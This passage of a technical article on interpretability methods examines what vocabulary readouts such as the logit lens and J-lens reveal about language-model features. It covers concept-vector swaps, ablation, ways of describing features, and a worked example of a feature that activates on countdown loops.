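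$$R = \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}_x\,\Delta(x)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}_x\lVert \Delta(x)\rVert^2}$$

is 1 when the change is the same in every text and close to 0 when the changes have nothing in common. A neuron that raises *red* by 2 in each of 100 texts has an $R$ of 1, and a corrected lens should find *red*. A neuron that raises a different name by 2 in each text has an $R$ of 0.01, and no fixed token list can describe it.

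Ablating a component while freezing all later ones measures its direct effect, and freezing only some of them tests a particular route. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a test of this kind. Swapping the parts of concept vectors that lie outside the J-lens components brought the new word into Claude Sonnet 4.5's top five outputs in only 5 per cent of trials. When the researchers also held the relevant J-lens components at their original values, the figure fell to zero, so even this small effect had passed through J-lens directions.

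The weights can suggest which later heads and neurons to test. One can multiply a component's output direction by each later head's query and key matrices and compare the lengths of the results. If a few heads give much longer results than the rest, the direction may help to control where those heads attend. One can also look for later neurons whose input vectors are unusually close to the direction.

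In Sonnet 4.5, features with peaked token scores have more close connections to MLP neurons. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues took six equal-sized samples of sparse-autoencoder features, grouped by the kurtosis of their J-lens scores, and found the closest feature to each MLP neuron's input vector. If kurtosis made no difference, each sample would contain the closest feature for 17 per cent of neurons. In the early part of the readable layers, the figure was up to 42 per cent for the sample with the highest kurtosis and 6 per cent for the one with the lowest. A feature with an unreadable token list therefore tends to have fewer close connections. This would happen if the feature did nothing, but also if only a few specialised neurons used it.

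A reader who claims to have found a pattern that others missed in a token list should be able to use it to make a prediction. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested feature descriptions this way. They had a language model use a description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more strongly on average than the other five. Readers should also judge some lists from random directions, without being told which ones these are, to show how often they find patterns in noise.

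### Readouts that remain unexplained

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues report that they can usually make sense of J-lens lists in Sonnet 4.5's middle layers. They leave open whether the exceptions are due to noise from averaging the derivatives, concepts without a single-token name, or real content they fail to recognise. They are also unsure why the lists from the first third of the network are mostly noise.

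Researchers can test for noise by refitting the lens on different texts. In Ministral-3-8B, He and colleagues found that new texts in the same language rarely changed the top token, so this source of noise seems small there. Changing the language mattered much more. The English and Chinese lenses they fitted to Qwen3.5-9B with ridge regression gave different top tokens for up to 94 per cent of prompts. A list that is stable across texts in one language can therefore still depend partly on how researchers built the lens.

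Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues noticed that including the model's last layer in the derivatives sometimes added noisy tokens to the lists, so their standard lens for Sonnet 4.5 stops one layer earlier. They suggest the last layer mainly calibrates the prediction and contains less information about meaning.

These unexplained lists come from activations, which combine the outputs of many components. The sum of several features can produce an incoherent list even when each feature's own list is coherent, so an incoherent activation readout is weaker evidence about any single component than an incoherent weight projection is.

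### Why did the number-word swaps fail?

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether different parts of the model use the same J-lens vector for a word. In prompts such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak", they swapped the vectors for *France* and *China* and checked whether the answers changed to match. They tested four categories, each with four words and four questions, for a total of 48 swaps per category. The swaps produced the predicted answer in 42 of the 48 cases for countries and in none for number words, with months and animals in between.

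The researchers think of the J-lens as an approximation to a "workspace", a set of representations that many parts of the model share. They suggest that the model either handles small numbers outside this workspace or represents them inside it along directions that don't match the tokens for number words.

The failed swaps can't settle this because of how a swap works. If $c_s$ and $c_t$ are the activation's coordinates along the original word's vector $v_s$ and the new word's vector $v_t$, the swap adds

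$$\alpha\,(c_s - c_t)\,(v_t - v_s),$$

where $\alpha$ is normally 1. Number words had the weakest presence in the lens, so $c_s$ was probably close to $c_t$ and the swap changed little. The answers could then have stayed the same whether or not the model uses these directions. Doubling $\alpha$ raised the number of successes across all categories from 76 to 101 out of 192, so some of the failures came from swaps that were too weak.

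In the line-wrapping experiment, swapping the forties for the sixties changed the line length the model reported. The model can therefore use number tokens' directions for some purposes, but this result doesn't show how it represents small numbers when answering other questions.

A better test would start from the model's own representation of a number. Researchers could average the activations over texts that imply *three* without naming it, then subtract the average over texts that imply other numbers, as Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues did for other unspoken concepts. They could then swap this vector for the corresponding one for *five*. If the same swap worked for all four questions, the model would have a shared representation of the number that the J-lens misses. If each question needed a different vector, separate circuits would be more likely.

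### What activates a feature and what it promotes

Most automated methods describe a feature by the texts that activate it, while a vocabulary readout lists the tokens the feature promotes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two approaches on about 12,000 features and neurons from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2 2B and two versions of Llama-3.1 8B. GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions from the activating texts, from the top and bottom tokens of the readout, or from the tokens whose logits changed most when the researchers amplified the feature. The last method, TokenChange, includes indirect effects.

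The descriptions had to predict which sentences activated the feature and also match the feature's effect on the output. To test the second requirement, a judge model read three sets of text that the language model had written, one with the feature amplified and two with random features amplified instead. It then chose the set that best fitted the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

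Descriptions based on activating texts predicted activations better, and those based on outputs matched the amplified text better, with differences of as much as 15 to 30 per cent. Combining all three sources generally gave the best results on both tests, beating the best single source by 6 to 10 per cent for Gemma-2. For Llama's neurons, however, a method that generated several descriptions from activating texts and kept the best one predicted activations slightly better than the combinations did.

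Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the descriptions of 100 Gemma-2 features by hand:

| Relation between the two descriptions | Share |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| The readout gives a broader concept | 23% |
| They describe different aspects that fit together | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

One example is a feature that activates on texts about business and competition and promotes words about war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". Someone who saw only its token list would probably call it a warfare feature. But the comparison covered only descriptions that had passed both tests, so it doesn't show how often a feature with a clear input pattern has an incoherent token list.

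Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two sides separately, using the top 20 tokens of each feature's logit-lens readout. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplified the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and looked at the highest-ranked listed token. If its rank among $N$ tokens is $r$ and its probability is $p$, then

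$$S_{\text{out}} = \left[\left(1-\frac{r}{N}\right)p\right]_{\text{amplified}} - \left[\left(1-\frac{r}{N}\right)p\right]_{\text{normal}} .$$

Among 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B, few had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the network, input scores were high and output scores were close to zero. In the last third, the reverse was true, and in between, both scores were low.

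Arad and colleagues suggest that the features in between have intermediate roles. However, both scores depend on the logit-lens list. If the lens translates these layers badly, a feature could strongly promote a coherent group of words and still have an output score near zero, because those words aren't on its list. Repeating the test with tokens from the J-lens or TokenChange would help distinguish between these explanations.

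The output score can also identify features that are useful for steering, which means amplifying a feature to make the model write about a concept. Arad and colleagues tested this on the AxBench benchmark with the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 9B. At layer 20, keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546. AxBench had previously reported 0.191 for sparse-autoencoder features. At layer 31, the filter raised the score from 0.387 to 0.470. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 in both comparisons.

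### Coherent lists that mislead

Feature 9508 in layer 8 of Gemma-2 has five forms of *primary* as its top tokens. It activates strongly on that word, and its input score is 0.82, but its output score is 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model repeated *school*, as if the previous word had been *primary*. The top tokens correctly match the word that the feature detects, but the feature mainly affects what follows that word.

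A readable activation can also mislead us about what the model has recognised. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python. They did the same for verb tense, part of speech and capitalisation, with 24 texts for each property. The name of the imagined property typically rose by several standard deviations in the J-lens. The reading from a linear probe for each property, with its J-lens component removed, stayed within about one standard deviation of its normal value. Someone who read only the J-lens might conclude that the model had mistaken JavaScript for Python.

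The opposite happened with texts that really had the property. A past-tense sentence raised the tense probe's output by six standard deviations, while *past* stayed far down the J-lens ranking.

Even a recognizable word on a token list can be ambiguous. He and colleagues split the scores of 20 ambiguous words in Qwen3.5-2B into contributions from shared features. They identified the intended sense with about 90 per cent accuracy using eight features for each sense, compared with 41 per cent when they chose the features using shuffled labels.

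Selecting examples can make coherence seem more common than it is. Suppose one random direction in 10,000 gives a list that looks meaningful. A dictionary of a million features would then provide about 100 such lists even if its features were random directions. Sampling features at random avoids this problem. A list can also look meaningful because related tokens have similar vectors, so the random directions used for comparison should have the same covariance as the real ones. A later component may cancel a coherent write before it affects the output, so researchers still need to ablate the component that made the write.

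### How strong is incoherence as evidence?

Let $I$ mean that a component's list is incoherent, $V$ that its main role is to promote particular words, and $N$ that it has some other role. Then

$$\frac{P(N\mid I)}{P(V\mid I)} = \frac{P(I\mid N)}{P(I\mid V)}\cdot\frac{P(N)}{P(V)} .$$

Suppose 30 per cent of components that promote particular words have incoherent token lists, compared with 90 per cent of components with another role. An incoherent list then triples the odds that a component has another role. If a worse lens raised the first figure to 80 per cent, an incoherent list would raise those odds by only an eighth.

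The argument for a non-vocabulary role is strongest where the lens is reliable. Wrong coordinates can't explain an unreadable list in the last layer, because no later layer can translate the vector. Researchers found GPT-2's entropy neurons in that layer. In the middle layers, most features with flat J-lens scores activate on syntax or bookkeeping, and the tense experiment shows the model can represent a property without its name appearing near the top of the list. If a component also responds consistently to one kind of text, and removing it changes the output, a role outside the vocabulary is the most likely explanation.

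But the descriptions of those flat features come from the texts that activate them, which show what a feature detects, not how the model uses it. To estimate $P(I\mid V)$, researchers would also need a group of components known, from evidence other than token lists, to promote particular words. Without such a group, an incoherent logit-lens list from an early or middle layer hardly changes the odds. It is better to suspend judgement there until a corrected lens and ablation have ruled out some of the alternatives.

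### One feature, test by test

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a Sonnet 4.5 feature that activates on the loop variable in a for-loop that counts down, such as `i` in `for (i = 9; i >= 0; i--)`. The feature's top J-lens tokens are unrelated to loops. The first three tests can use published results, while the last two use hypothetical numbers.

1. **Random baseline.** The feature's excess kurtosis is only 0.3, so it doesn't promote any large group of tokens much more than the rest. But kurtosis can miss a group of only a few tokens, so someone still has to read the list.

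2. **Corrected lens.** The list already comes from the J-lens, so wrong coordinates are a less likely explanation than they would be with the logit lens. The vocabulary probably has no single token for "variable in a loop that counts down", so the next step is a lens for whole phrases.

3. **Activating texts.** The published examples have a clear pattern, which makes noise or several unrelated roles less likely. To confirm this, researchers should check weaker activations, and also loops that use the same variable name but count up.

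4. **Ablation.** At the last `i` in the example, the model has to choose between `--` and `++`. Suppose the logit of `--` is normally 4 higher. Removing the feature there reduces the gap to 1 when later components are free to respond, but only to 3.9 when they are frozen. The direct effect is then 0.1 and the indirect effect 2.9. If the gap doesn't change at all, either the feature isn't needed here or another component has taken over.

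5. **Connections to later components.** Researchers compare the feature's direction with later neurons' input vectors and later heads' query and key matrices. Suppose one neuron's input vector matches closely, and its output vector raises `--` and lowers `++`. They then remove the feature from that neuron's input alone. If the gap again falls to about 1, the feature affects the choice mainly by activating this neuron, whose own token list is readable.
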